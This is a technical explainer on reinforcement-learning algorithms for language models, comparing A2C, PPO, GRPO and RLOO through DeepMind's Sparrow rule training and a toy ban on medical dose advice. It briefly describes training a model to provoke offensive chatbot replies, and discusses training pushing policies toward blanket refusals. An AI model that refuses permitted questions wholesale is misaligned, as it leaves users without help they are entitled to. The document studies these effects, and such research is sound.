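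A2C has no built-in limit on how far one update can move the policy. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), a thesis on training agents in simulated environments, describes A2C as sensitive to step size because too large a step can lead to bad behaviour that then reinforces itself. For example, one oversized step might make the policy refuse every question about drugs. The next batch would contain only refusals, which all earn the same rule reward, so the rule reward would not push the policy back. PPO limits each change to the policy and reuses each batch for several updates, although *A2C is a special case of PPO* (Huang, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2022) shows that A2C is PPO with particular settings.

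### Two earlier DeepMind projects

DeepMind had already used nearly the same set-up twice in 2022. In the first project, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, trained a 280-billion-parameter model to write questions that would provoke a chatbot into offensive replies. A classifier judged the replies, and the reward rose with its estimate that a reply was offensive. The loss combined the A2C loss with a KL penalty:

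loss = (1 − α) · A2C loss + α · KL penalty

Dividing by 1 − α shows that this is equivalent to a KL coefficient β of α/(1 − α), so the three values of α that the researchers tried, 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3, correspond to β of about 0.67, 0.54 and 0.43. The results show how quickly A2C can narrow a policy as the penalty weakens:

| Training of the question writer | Questions that drew an offensive reply | Three-word sequences that were unique |
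|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 8.7% | 61.6% |
| A2C, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 60.5% |
| A2C, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| A2C, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 23.3% |

At α = 0.3, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because training had rewarded the policy for asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible. The equivalent in a model trained on a ban would be giving the same stock refusal every time.

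The second project was GopherCite, a model of the same size that answers questions and supports each answer with a quotation from a web page. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues trained it with A2C for 520 steps against a reward model of human preferences (*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, 2022). They compared KL weights of 0.1 and 0.05 and chose 0.1. On questions that called for explanations, raters found 46.3% of the trained model's answers both plausible and supported by the quotation, compared with 36.4% before reinforcement learning. On short factual questions, the figure rose from 50.4% to 60.9%. Each percentage has a margin of error of more than seven points.

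The A2C model's lead over the supervised model was less consistent when the system generated many answers and the reward model picked the best. On the factual questions, the supervised model then scored 80.0% and the A2C model 74.8%. Menick and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had made the answers less varied, so the reward model had less to choose from. They also note that training included more explanatory questions than factual ones.

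### The Sparrow training run

Sparrow's policy started as Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned it on answers that raters preferred and on dialogues that broke no rule.

Each training episode was a single statement that continued a conversation, so the choice of conversations determined which rules the policy had a chance to break. Glaese and colleagues drew them from four sources:

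- questions from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations;
- conversations between people and earlier models, some of them attempts to provoke a violation, cut off at a random point so that Sparrow could continue;
- questions written by Chinchilla in response to prompts such as a request for a list of "medical" or "legal" questions to ask an AI;
- conversations that Sparrow had produced by talking to itself.

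The last source is self-play. The training program picks a conversation from a buffer, adds a prompt for the role that comes next, and has the policy write one statement, which can be a user message, an assistant message or a search query. For a search query, the program also fetches results from Google. If the statement is well formed and its reward exceeds a minimum, the program puts the extended conversation back in the buffer, up to 12 statements. The assistant's statements receive both preference and rule rewards, while user statements and search queries receive only preference rewards, so Sparrow could play a rude or manipulative user without a penalty from the rule classifier.

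A statement that breaks a rule and scores below the minimum reward still counts in the update, but the conversation does not continue from it. The policy may therefore get little training in recovering from mistakes.

Each update used an effective batch of 16 statements and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, the same values as in the red-teaming project. The researchers also rescaled any gradient with a norm above 1, which limits the influence of an unusual batch. A batch of 16 is small for learning a ban, because if the policy broke the rules in 1% of its statements, about 85% of batches would contain no violation, even if every statement came from the assistant.

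The critic, or value head, was a small network with two hidden layers of 2,048 units. It took the language model's internal representation at each token as input and shared most of its layers with the policy and the reward models, which saved memory. The researchers trained only the top 16 of the language model's 80 layers and froze the rest.

The KL penalty, with a weight of 0.2, replaced the entropy bonus that A2C implementations typically use to keep a policy's choices varied. An entropy bonus favours any spread of probability, including over nonsense, whereas the KL penalty favours the variety that the starting model already had. The weight is not directly comparable with GopherCite's 0.1, because a penalty's strength depends on the scale of the rewards and Sparrow's rewards had been whitened.

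### REINFORCE with a baseline, and V-MPO

Glaese and colleagues describe their algorithm as A2C "or equivalently REINFORCE with baseline". The two are equivalent here because Sparrow's critic only supplies a learned baseline. Many actor-critic methods also add up the rewards from a few steps and use the critic's prediction in place of the later rewards. This reduces noise, but errors in the critic can then push the policy in the wrong direction. Sparrow's episodes are short enough to run to the end, where the only reward arrives. That reward is not discounted, so the algorithm can use its actual value for every token.

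The researchers also tried V-MPO, which Song, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) had proposed as an alternative to policy gradients because those can be very noisy and need careful tuning to stop the policy from collapsing. V-MPO had beaten previously reported scores on two large sets of game-like tasks, but on Sparrow it brought no significant improvement and took more computation. Glaese and colleagues mention this result in a single sentence without figures, so it is weak evidence about V-MPO in general.

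Sparrow's success shows that A2C can train a large model on written rules. DeepMind did not test A2C against PPO on Sparrow, so the result does not show which algorithm is better.

### The mismatch from nucleus sampling

The policy gradient formula requires answers drawn from the policy's full distribution, but during training Sparrow generated text by nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling. At each step, this method keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, here 0.8. It discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities.

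Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the third would begin a prohibited statement of an ibuprofen dose. Nucleus sampling keeps the first two, with rescaled probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375. Training never samples the dose here, so it never directly corrects the model's tendency to give one. Sparrow used the same sampling method in conversations with people, who would not have seen the dose either. But if a developer later switched to sampling from the full distribution, the 15% chance of a violation would return.

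The mismatch also undermines the proof about baselines, because the proof averages over the full policy. If every answer had an advantage of +1, the average update should be zero. With nucleus sampling, the average update at a step size of 1 raises the model's raw scores for the first two tokens by 0.125 and 0.075, and lowers the other two by 0.15 and 0.05. The policy becomes more certain of the tokens that were already most likely, without learning anything about the rule. An accurate critic reduces this effect by keeping the average advantage near zero.

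Glaese and colleagues acknowledged the mismatch but did not correct it. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) warns that a gap between the sampling distribution and the policy can make training unstable or cause it to fail. It describes a correction that weights each sample by the ratio of its probabilities under the two distributions, up to a cap. In the example, that ratio is 0.8 for both of the tokens that can occur, and weighting cannot restore a token that is never sampled. *Stale but Stable* (2026) suggests either excluding the same tokens when computing the gradient or turning off the truncation during training. Its experiments used the second approach.

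The mismatch may matter more for bans than for other goals, because bans produce many negative advantages. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), which trained a model on mathematics problems, plain REINFORCE performed much worse as the training answers came from a distribution further from the policy's own, and the paper attributes this to answers with negative rewards. Its experiments did not isolate the effect of nucleus sampling, and nobody has reported how much the mismatch affected Sparrow.

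### What reduced the violations

In the main test, people tried to make Sparrow break one of 18 rules and succeeded in 8% of conversations. A2C was not solely responsible for this rate, because Sparrow also generated eight candidate answers each time and showed the user the one that scored best with the reward models. According to Glaese and colleagues, both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning lowered the violation rate compared with Chinchilla given only a prompt describing good behaviour. Combining reinforcement learning with selection from eight candidates gave the best balance between avoiding violations and producing answers that people preferred.

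In a separate test, Sparrow supported its factual claims better when it selected from more candidate answers. Raters judged 68% of the A2C model's answers with evidence to be plausible and supported when it chose between two candidates, and 78% when it chose among eight. The supervised model reached 76% with eight candidates, so reinforcement learning added little on this measure once selection was in place. Selection requires extra computation for every answer, while reinforcement learning requires it only during training.

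The researchers also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. They used A2C to train several models from Chinchilla, varying the reward and the training conversations. These models did not use search or selection among candidates.

The model trained with only the preference reward and ordinary conversations gave answers that people liked much more than the prompted Chinchilla's, but it broke the rules more often. Adding either adversarial conversations or the rule reward lowered the violation rate. The model trained with both had the lowest rate, and people still clearly preferred it to the prompted Chinchilla.

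The algorithm was the same in every run, so the differences came from the reward and the prompts. The first run shows that A2C will raise the violation rate if the reward favours rule-breaking answers. Adversarial conversations help because the policy has to produce a violation before training can penalise it directly. The rule reward makes that penalty larger and more specific. Glaese and colleagues thought their own work under-explored the choice of conversations and rewards.

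### Rules that did not improve

Training did not reduce violations of the rules against stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, microaggressions and insults. Glaese and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Sparrow often found convincing web pages that supported medical advice or stereotyped opinions, partly because the researchers had not blocked forums. To protect the raters' well-being, the researchers had also collected less data for some rules. Finally, some raters may have unknowingly preferred answers that broke a rule.

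The numbers of ratings only partly support the second explanation:

| Rule against | Ratings collected | Share of ratings that found a violation | Among the five that did not improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 1,168 | 19% | Yes |
| Legal advice | 1,022 | 8% | Yes |
| Insults | 562 | 14% | Yes |
| Stereotypes | 546 | 14% | Yes |
| Microaggressions | 515 | 10% | Yes |
| Financial advice | 1,013 | 16% | No |
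| Threats | 517 | 9% | No |
| Sexual aggression | 284 | 13% | No |

The rule against medical advice had more ratings than the rule against financial advice, and about four times as many as the rule against sexual aggression, so a shortage of data cannot be the whole explanation. Some rules, such as the one against microaggressions, are probably also harder to judge.

For medical advice, the reward may have been part of the problem. The preference model gave high scores to factual answers with clear supporting evidence. A dose quoted from a health website fits that description, and its preference score may have outweighed the diluted penalty for breaking one rule out of 23. A2C would then have made the violation more likely, and any other algorithm that maximised the same reward would have tended to do the same.

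Training also lowered the model's accuracy on some questions in a test of social bias. These questions did not contain enough information to answer, so the correct response was "I don't know". Accuracy on them fell from 87% for the prompted Chinchilla to 65% after reinforcement learning, mainly because the trained model was less likely to say that it didn't know. Its wrong answers tended to follow stereotypes. No single rule covered this side effect, and the rule classifier judged one conversation at a time, so it could not detect a bias that appears only across many answers.

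## PPO and what it adds

A2C uses each batch of answers for one update and then discards it. This takes a lot of compute if the policy is large, or if a judge has to check every answer against 23 rules. Taking several steps on the same batch would reduce that compute, but the policy gradient formula holds only for answers from the current policy, and after the first step the answers come from an earlier one. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017) reported that repeated steps with the plain formula often changed the policy so much that they ruined it. PPO addresses this by correcting for the difference between the current policy and the one that wrote the answers, and by removing the incentive to move far from that earlier policy.

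### The algorithm step by step

1. Have the current policy write answers to a batch of prompts, and record the probability it gave to each token. This version of the policy is now the "old" policy, π_old.
2. Score each answer. Many implementations also subtract the KL penalty here, token by token.
3. Use the critic to estimate an advantage for every token.
4. Split the batch into mini-batches, and take one gradient step on the policy and the critic for each.
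5. Repeat step 4 for a chosen number of passes over the batch.
6. Discard the batch and start again with the updated policy.

Two passes over a batch split into four mini-batches make eight updates, where A2C would make one.

### The probability ratio

For each token, PPO compares its probability under the policy now with its probability when the answer was written:

ρₜ = π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / π_old(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

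The ratio is 1 before the first update, then rises if the token becomes more likely and falls if it becomes less likely. Without clipping, PPO would maximise the average of ρₜ · Aₜ, whose gradient is ρₜ · Aₜ · ∇ log π. This is the A2C gradient with each token weighted by ρₜ. The toy policy's first update on the ibuprofen batch lowers its violation rate from 12.5% to 11.4%, so the sampled violation then has a weight of 0.91.

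An exact correction would also have to multiply the ratios of the other tokens in the answer. Such products quickly become extreme, since 200 tokens with a ratio of 1.01 each give a product of 7.3. PPO instead treats each token separately, which makes the correction less exact.

### The clipped objective

PPO then limits the benefit of moving the ratio away from 1:

L_clip = E[ min( ρₜ · Aₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aₜ ) ]

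The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With the common setting ε = 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. With the advantages from the A2C example, +0.1 for compliant answers and −0.9 for the violation, these cases can arise:

| Answer | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Smaller of the two | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.080 | 0.075 | Raises the probability |
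| Compliant | 1.10 | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.110 | Raises the probability |
| Compliant | 1.25 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.120 | None |
| Violation | 0.75 | −0.675 | −0.720 | −0.720 | None |
| Violation | 0.90 | −0.810 | −0.810 | −0.810 | Lowers the probability |
| Violation | 1.30 | −1.170 | −1.080 | −1.170 | Lowers the probability |

A clipped term is constant, so its gradient is zero. Lambert explains that the gradient vanishes only when the policy has already moved a token's probability in the desired direction and past the clipping limit. If other updates have moved the probability the wrong way, the gradient still pushes it back.

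The toy policy shows the effect over several steps. Treat each answer as a single action and take four steps of size 1 on the same batch:

| Steps taken | Ratio for the violation | Violation rate with clipping | Violation rate without clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 0.91 | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| 2 | 0.83 | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| 3 | 0.76 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 4 | 0.76 | 9.5% | 8.8% |

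After the third step the ratio is below 0.8, and the violation contributes nothing more. Only the small push from the compliant answers remains.

So one batch can cut the probability of a prohibited token by roughly a fifth before that token's own gradient stops. At that rate, a token with a probability of 12.5% needs 22 batches to fall below 0.1%, even if every batch contains it. The limit is useful when a classifier wrongly labels a harmless referral as medical advice, because it reduces the damage one batch can do to that answer.

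The limit is loose, though. A single large step can overshoot it, as the third step did, and updates driven by other tokens can lower the probability further. The limit also applies to each token separately, so if each of 20 tokens falls to 0.8 of its old probability, the whole answer becomes about 87 times less likely.

Clipping also limits how quickly rare good answers become more likely. Suppose the policy nearly always refuses, and the token that begins a helpful referral has a probability of 1%. With an upper limit of 1.2, that probability takes 22 batches to pass 50%. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, has an upper limit of 1.28, with which it would take 16. Some implementations add another limit for negative advantages, by default at a ratio of 3. This protects training from very large gradients, but a prohibited token that has become more than three times as likely gets no correction from that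 batch.

Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), PPO's predecessor, instead limited the KL divergence between the old and new policies, which required a more complicated calculation. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as a way to approximate that limit with less computation.

The original evidence for clipping came from seven simulated robotics tasks. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues trained small networks three times on each task and scaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. With the ratio but no clipping, the average score was −0.39, because on one task training left the policy far worse than random. With clipping, the average was 0.76 at ε = 0.1, 0.82 at 0.2 and 0.70 at 0.3. The best version with a KL penalty against the old policy averaged 0.74.

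### Generalised advantage estimation

PPO usually estimates advantages by a method from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. It starts from the change in the critic's prediction at each token:

δₜ = rₜ + γ · Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

Here rₜ is the reward received at that token, and γ is the discount, normally 1 for language models. If the only reward comes at the end, δₜ is Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ for every token but the last, and R − Vₜ for the last. The advantage adds up these changes from the current token onwards, with weights that shrink by a factor λ at each step:

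Aₜ = δₜ + γλ · δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² · δₜ₊₂ + …

At λ = 0, only the immediate change counts. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is R − Vₜ, as in Sparrow's training. Suppose an answer ends with "take 400 mg", the critic makes the predictions below, and the final reward is 0:

| Token | Prediction before it | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
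| "take" | 0.9 | −0.10 | −0.85 | −0.90 |
| "400" | 0.8 | −0.70 | −0.79 | −0.80 |
| "mg" | 0.1 | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| end of answer | 0.1 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

With λ = 0, most of the blame falls on the number. With λ = 0.95, a common default for language models according to Lambert, the table looks much like the one for λ = 1 because the answer is short. In a longer text, the blame passed back to earlier tokens would halve about every 14 tokens.

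A lower λ reduces noise but relies more on the critic. Suppose the critic has not learned to recognise doses and predicts 0.9 throughout, and the model states a dose 100 tokens before the end. With λ = 1, that token gets an advantage of −0.9. With λ = 0.95, it gets −0.005, and nearly all the penalty falls on the polite closing sentences. A critic can also cause over-refusal. If its prediction drops from 0.9 to 0.2 whenever the model mentions a drug, λ = 0 gives the drug's name an advantage of −0.7 even in a compliant answer, while λ = 1 gives it +0.1. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues consider such systematic errors more harmful than noise, because collecting more samples does not remove them.

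Recent measurements suggest that critics often can't give the detailed estimates that a low λ requires. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a critic on maths problems and tested it on unfinished answers. After 256 tokens, its AUC for predicting which answers would succeed was 0.96, mainly because it recognised hard problems. Among attempts at the same problem, its AUC was only 0.53, close to chance, and took 4,096 tokens to reach 0.84. A critic for a ban on medical advice might likewise learn to rate questions about drugs as risky well before it can tell which answers break the rule. But a dose is visible as soon as the model writes it, so this task may be easier than predicting whether a long calculation will be correct.

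### The value loss

As in A2C, the critic learns by reducing its squared error, L_V = (Vₜ − Vₜ_target)². The target is the critic's earlier prediction plus the estimated advantage, which at λ = 1 is simply the reward. If the policy and critic share layers, PPO maximises one combined objective:

L = L_clip − c₁ · L_V + c₂ · S

The coefficient c₁ weights the critic's error, and c₂ weights S, the entropy bonus also common in A2C. Lambert describes the critic in PPO as another full copy of the language model, often initialised from the reward model, whereas Sparrow's critic was a small network. If the KL penalty is part of the reward, the critic must also predict future penalties. Some implementations limit how far the critic's predictions can change on one batch.

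A new critic can be worse than having none. At the start of Li and colleagues' training, the critic's errors varied about 33 times as much as the rewards it was meant to predict. After 800 steps, it explained roughly 55% of the variation in rewards. Setting λ = 1 minimises the harm a bad critic does.

### Why A2C is a special case of PPO

Huang and colleagues proved the equivalence in a few lines. Suppose PPO makes one pass over the batch without splitting it. The policy has not changed since it wrote the answers, so every ratio is 1. Clipping has nothing to act on, and the two terms inside the minimum are equal. The gradient is then

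∇(ρₜ · Aₜ) = Aₜ · ∇π / π_old = Aₜ · ∇π / π = Aₜ · ∇ log π

which is the A2C gradient. The formulas for the objectives look different, but they push the policy in exactly the same direction by the same amount.

Standard software also gives the two algorithms different defaults. To make them match, Huang and colleagues changed these settings in PPO:

- the optimiser, from Adam to RMSprop, with A2C's constant learning rate of 0.0007;
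- the number of actions collected before each update, to 5;
- λ, to 1;
- the number of passes, to 1, with the whole batch in a single update;
- normalisation of the advantages, to off;
- clipping of the critic's predictions, to off.

The two algorithms produced identical models when trained with the same random seed for 3,000 steps on CartPole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a moving cart.

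Comparing A2C with PPO therefore means comparing settings. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues tested both on 49 Atari games, along with ACER, an actor-critic method that reuses old experience. PPO had the highest average score over the whole of training in 30 games, ACER in 18 and A2C in one. PPO's advantage over A2C could have come from the extra passes, λ, longer stretches of play between updates or the optimiser, and the comparison does not separate these. PPO with one pass, λ = 1 and otherwise matching settings would have trained Sparrow the same way as A2C.

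Lambert points out that the ratios differ from 1 even before any update if separate programs generate text and compute gradients, and the developer takes the old probabilities from the program that generates text.

### The ingredients that made PPO work on language models

Some of PPO's many other settings have mattered more than the clip range. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) added three ingredients, one after another, to a basic version of PPO with batches of 64 answers. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model on dialogue, scored by a separate reward model, and a 34-billion-parameter model on programming problems at three levels of difficulty. The programming columns give the share of problems solved within five attempts.

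| Training | Dialogue score | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| Advantage normalisation added | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Large batches added | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| Moving-average reference model added | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

Basic PPO achieved about 94% of the total improvement on dialogue, and the ingredients hardly mattered. On programming, it made the model much worse, and normalisation alone reversed most of the decline. The programming reward was 10 if the program passed every test and 0 otherwise, which is closer to a yes/no verdict on a rule than a graded preference score is. However, Xu and colleagues did not test the ingredients on rule compliance. They also added them in a fixed order, so the table doesn't show what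 each would do alone.

Advantage normalisation subtracts the batch's average advantage and divides by its standard deviation. In the ibuprofen batch, it turns +0.1 into +0.38 and −0.9 into −2.65. If only one answer in 512 breaks the rule and the critic predicts the same reward for all of them, the violation gets about −22.6 and each compliant answer +0.04. Normalisation amplifies the effect of rare violations on training, along with that of rare mistakes by the judge. In a batch without violations, it can magnify meaningless differences between scores such as 0.98 and 0.97.

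The third ingredient moves the reference model slowly towards the policy, so that the KL penalty does not hold the policy close to its starting point. Xu and colleagues argue that a fixed reference can be too restrictive on hard tasks. A moving reference has a drawback for training on rules, because it would gradually follow a policy that drifts towards refusing everything. In separate runs on dialogue, the strength of the penalty mattered more than any of the three ingredients. The score was 0.705 with no penalty, 0.718 at β = 0.1 and 0.629 at β = 0.2.

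These models are now old, and newer work supports some of the ingredients more than others. Li and colleagues normalised advantages in their final recipe and found large batches reliable, since all 25 of their runs with one update per batch of 1,024 answers were stable. They used no KL penalty, so they did not test a moving reference. *Turn-PPO* (2025), which trained agents on tasks such as shopping on a simulated website, found that the variety of prompts in a batch also matters, because for a fixed number of answers PPO did best with one answer per prompt. GRPO cannot work this way because it has no critic. For a developer with many rules, using one answer per prompt means training on more situations in which the policy might break a rule.

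### When clipping and the ratio matter

With one update per batch of fresh answers, the ratio and clipping have no effect. Li and colleagues confirmed this on language models, finding that clipping affected no tokens in their single-update runs. Lambert notes that developers often train this way, which leaves the KL penalty, if there is one, as the main limit on how far the policy moves. The developers of Tülu 3, an open family of models, made four passes over each batch for the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions, but only one for the 405-billion version, to keep training stable. DAPO makes 16 updates per batch. Even with several updates, the policy may move too little for clipping to matter. *Back to Basics* (2024) reports that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average in its preference training.

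Clipping matters more when each batch of answers is used for many updates. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes a test on school maths problems with a model of about a billion parameters. The researchers split each batch of 256 answers into 32 consecutive updates, so the last update used answers from a policy 32 versions old. Training on fresh answers reached 52.6% accuracy. Runs that clipped per token or per answer reached 52.1% to 53.8%, while runs without clipping, including those that used the ratio alone, reached only 46.3% to 49.1%. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) found clipping necessary with as few as two updates per batch. Its experiments also needed a technique that keeps the model's choice of internal sub-networks consistent between updates.

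Clipping doesn't always make it safe to reuse a batch for several updates. Li and colleagues counted a run as failed if the variety of the policy's choices collapsed or grew out of control. By that measure, 23 of their 29 runs with several updates per batch failed, compared with 8 of 45 runs with one update. All eight multi-update runs with the standard clip range of 0.2 failed. The runs also differed in their starting models, rewards and length limits, so the number of updates may not explain the whole gap. Their results may differ from the school maths result because their runs had much longer answers, or because they judged failure by variety rather than accuracy.

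Old answers can still be worth using. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) trained a model on a fixed set of its own answers to maths problems. Small batches, which allowed many updates on increasingly old answers, gave an average accuracy of 44.2%, compared with 41.9% for large batches and fewer updates. With the number of updates held constant, occasionally generating new answers still helped.

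Fresh answers probably matter more for a ban than for maths. Once training has made "take 400 mg" less likely, the policy may start writing "two tablets should do", and an old batch cannot contain a violation the policy has only just learned. Reusing a batch makes most sense when generating or judging answers takes most of the compute, or when generation runs on separate machines and the answers arrive a few updates late. In those cases the developer needs the ratio and some form of clipping. A developer who makes one update on each fresh batch can leave both out, and the critic is then the main difference between PPO and REINFORCE.

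## Methods without a critic: REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO

REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO get a baseline by averaging rewards that the judge has already given, instead of training a critic to predict rewards. Without a critic to predict the reward partway through an answer, they normally give every token in the answer the same advantage.

### REINFORCE with a moving average

REINFORCE treats the whole answer as one action. In the version that *Back to Basics* tested, the baseline is the average of all rewards so far in training:

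A = R − (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_S) / S

If that average is 0.9 when the eight ibuprofen answers arrive, each compliant answer gets an advantage of +0.1 and the violation gets −0.9. A2C gave the same advantages with its critic at 0.9.

This baseline is the same for every prompt, unlike a critic's estimate. Suppose the policy always complies on half of the training prompts and complies 80% of the time on the rest, so the average reward is 0.9. Every answer to a prompt in the first half then gets an advantage of +0.1, although the policy has nothing to learn there. The resulting updates cancel out over many samples, but they add noise.

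### RLOO

RLOO samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each one with the others. With k answers, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (sum of the other rewards) / (k − 1)

For the answer that names a dose, the other seven rewards are all 1, so its advantage is 0 − 1 = −1. For a compliant answer, the other seven rewards are six 1s and a 0, so its advantage is 1 − 6/7, or about +0.14. An answer's own reward isn't part of its baseline, so the average update remains correct.

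The advantages in a group add up to zero (here, 7 × 1/7 − 1 = 0). If all eight answers begin with "For back pain", the updates to the probabilities of those opening tokens cancel exactly, and training changes only what comes after the answers diverge. This is a rough substitute for a critic's token-by-token credit. With the moving-average baseline of 0.9, the advantages add up to −0.2, so the update would make the harmless opening slightly less likely.

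### GRPO

Lambert traces GRPO to *DeepSeekMath*, a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek on training models for mathematics. GRPO keeps PPO's ratio and clipping but replaces the critic with a comparison within the group:

1. Sample a group of G answers to each prompt and score them.
2. Subtract the group's average reward from each reward, and divide by the group's standard deviation.
3. Give the result to every token in the answer as its advantage.
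4. Update the policy with PPO's clipped objective, averaged over the tokens of each answer and then over the group.
5. Apply the KL penalty, if there is one, directly in the loss. RLOO usually subtracts it from the reward.

The average reward in the ibuprofen group is 0.875 and the standard deviation is √(0.875 × 0.125), or about 0.33. The violation gets an advantage of (0 − 0.875)/0.33 = −2.65, and each compliant answer gets +0.38, the same values as after advantage normalisation in PPO. The variant Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its advantages are −0.875 and +0.125. Lambert shows that multiplying these by G/(G − 1), here 8/7, gives the RLOO advantages.

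| Group of eight | RLOO: compliant | RLOO: violation | GRPO: compliant | GRPO: violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 compliant | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 7 compliant, 1 violation | +0.14 | −1.00 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 4 compliant, 4 violations | +0.57 | −0.57 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 compliant, 7 violations | +1.00 | −0.14 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 8 violations | – | 0 | – | 0 |

Averaging over each answer's tokens penalises long violations less per token than short ones. A 50-token violation gets a penalty of 0.053 per token, while a 400-token violation gets 0.0066. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), the paper that proposed Dr. GRPO, calls this a length bias and also found it in several open-source versions of PPO. Among compliant answers, the bias favours short ones. A 20-token refusal gets ten times as much encouragement per token as a 200-token pharmacist referral, which could contribute to over-refusal.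 Dr. GRPO instead divides by the same constant for every answer.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

The standard deviation of a group of 0s and 1s is largest when the group is evenly split and shrinks as one outcome becomes rare. Dividing by it doubles the advantages in a group split 4–4 and roughly triples them in a group split 7–1. If 63 answers comply and one doesn't, it multiplies them by about eight, and the violation gets an advantage of −7.9. RLOO would give a single violation −1 in both the 7–1 group and the 63–1 group.

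*What Broke & Why* (2026) objects that this puts the most weight on prompts that are almost decided, and less on evenly split prompts, which have more to teach. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works out the weight exactly. If the policy complies with probability p and the group is large, GRPO multiplies the gradient of p by

1 / √(p(1 − p))

This is 2 when p is 50% and about 10 when p is 1% or 99%. It is the derivative of 2 arcsin √p, so GRPO in effect maximises that instead of p. Raising compliance from 98% to 99% therefore counts about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%.

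That may be an advantage when training a model to follow a ban. If a prompt draws banned medical advice 2% of the time, that is still a problem, even though a maths problem solved 98% of the time needs little more practice. Raising compliance from 98% to 99% halves the violations. Lambert makes a similar point about hard problems, where the only correct answer in a group may be the most useful example.

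Like PPO's normalisation, the division magnifies the judge's mistakes. If seven harmless answers score 0.98 and an eighth scores 0.97, GRPO gives the eighth an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had named a dose, while RLOO gives it −0.01. A developer who uses GRPO with a judge that outputs probabilities may need to round the scores or skip groups whose scores barely differ.

Small groups limit the magnification. In a group of eight, no answer can have an advantage beyond ±√7 (about ±2.65), however rare its outcome. For a violation that occurs 1% of the time, standardising with the true average and standard deviation would give −9.95. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves more generally that once training ignores groups with identical rewards, the remaining advantages are biased, and that dividing by the standard deviation rescales the bias without removing it. On hard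 prompts, the method underestimates the value of a correct answer. By symmetry, it underestimates how bad a violation is on prompts where the policy nearly always complies.

### REINFORCE and RLOO against PPO

*Back to Basics* compared these methods on summarising Reddit posts and answering in a dialogue, using Pythia and Llama models with about 7 billion parameters. The table shows how often GPT-4 chose the trained model's answer over the reference answer from the dataset.

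| Training | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Policy gradient with a learned baseline | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE with a moving average | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, 2 answers per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, 4 answers per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

According to the paper's summary, the most basic policy gradient beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 points of win rate. Those figures are for the version in the second row of the table, which still trains a critic, and its smallest lead in the table is 2.8 points. REINFORCE without a critic beat PPO by 3.1 to 23.3 points, and RLOO with four answers by 10.3 to 32.1.

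*Back to Basics* argues that a language model needs less protection from noise than a robot or game-playing agent that starts from random behaviour. After the first token of an answer, the model typically put about 60% of its probability on a single next token and more than 90% on the 16 most likely. Large, destructive updates were therefore rare, clipping seldom took effect, and removing it slightly improved performance. The reward fell steadily as λ decreased.

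Some of the lead over PPO may come from a weak PPO run. In the dialogue test with Llama, GPT-4 chose the more helpful answer, and PPO's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 47 for REINFORCE and 61 for RLOO with four answers per prompt. RLOO was also tried with three learning rates, and PPO with only two.

In the same year, Xu and colleagues found that well-tuned PPO did better than DPO, a repeated version of DPO and two methods that train on rankings. The two results are compatible, because Xu and colleagues did not test REINFORCE or RLOO. Their PPO also differed from the one that lost in *Back to Basics*. It normalised the advantages and set λ to 1, the value that *Back to Basics* had found best.

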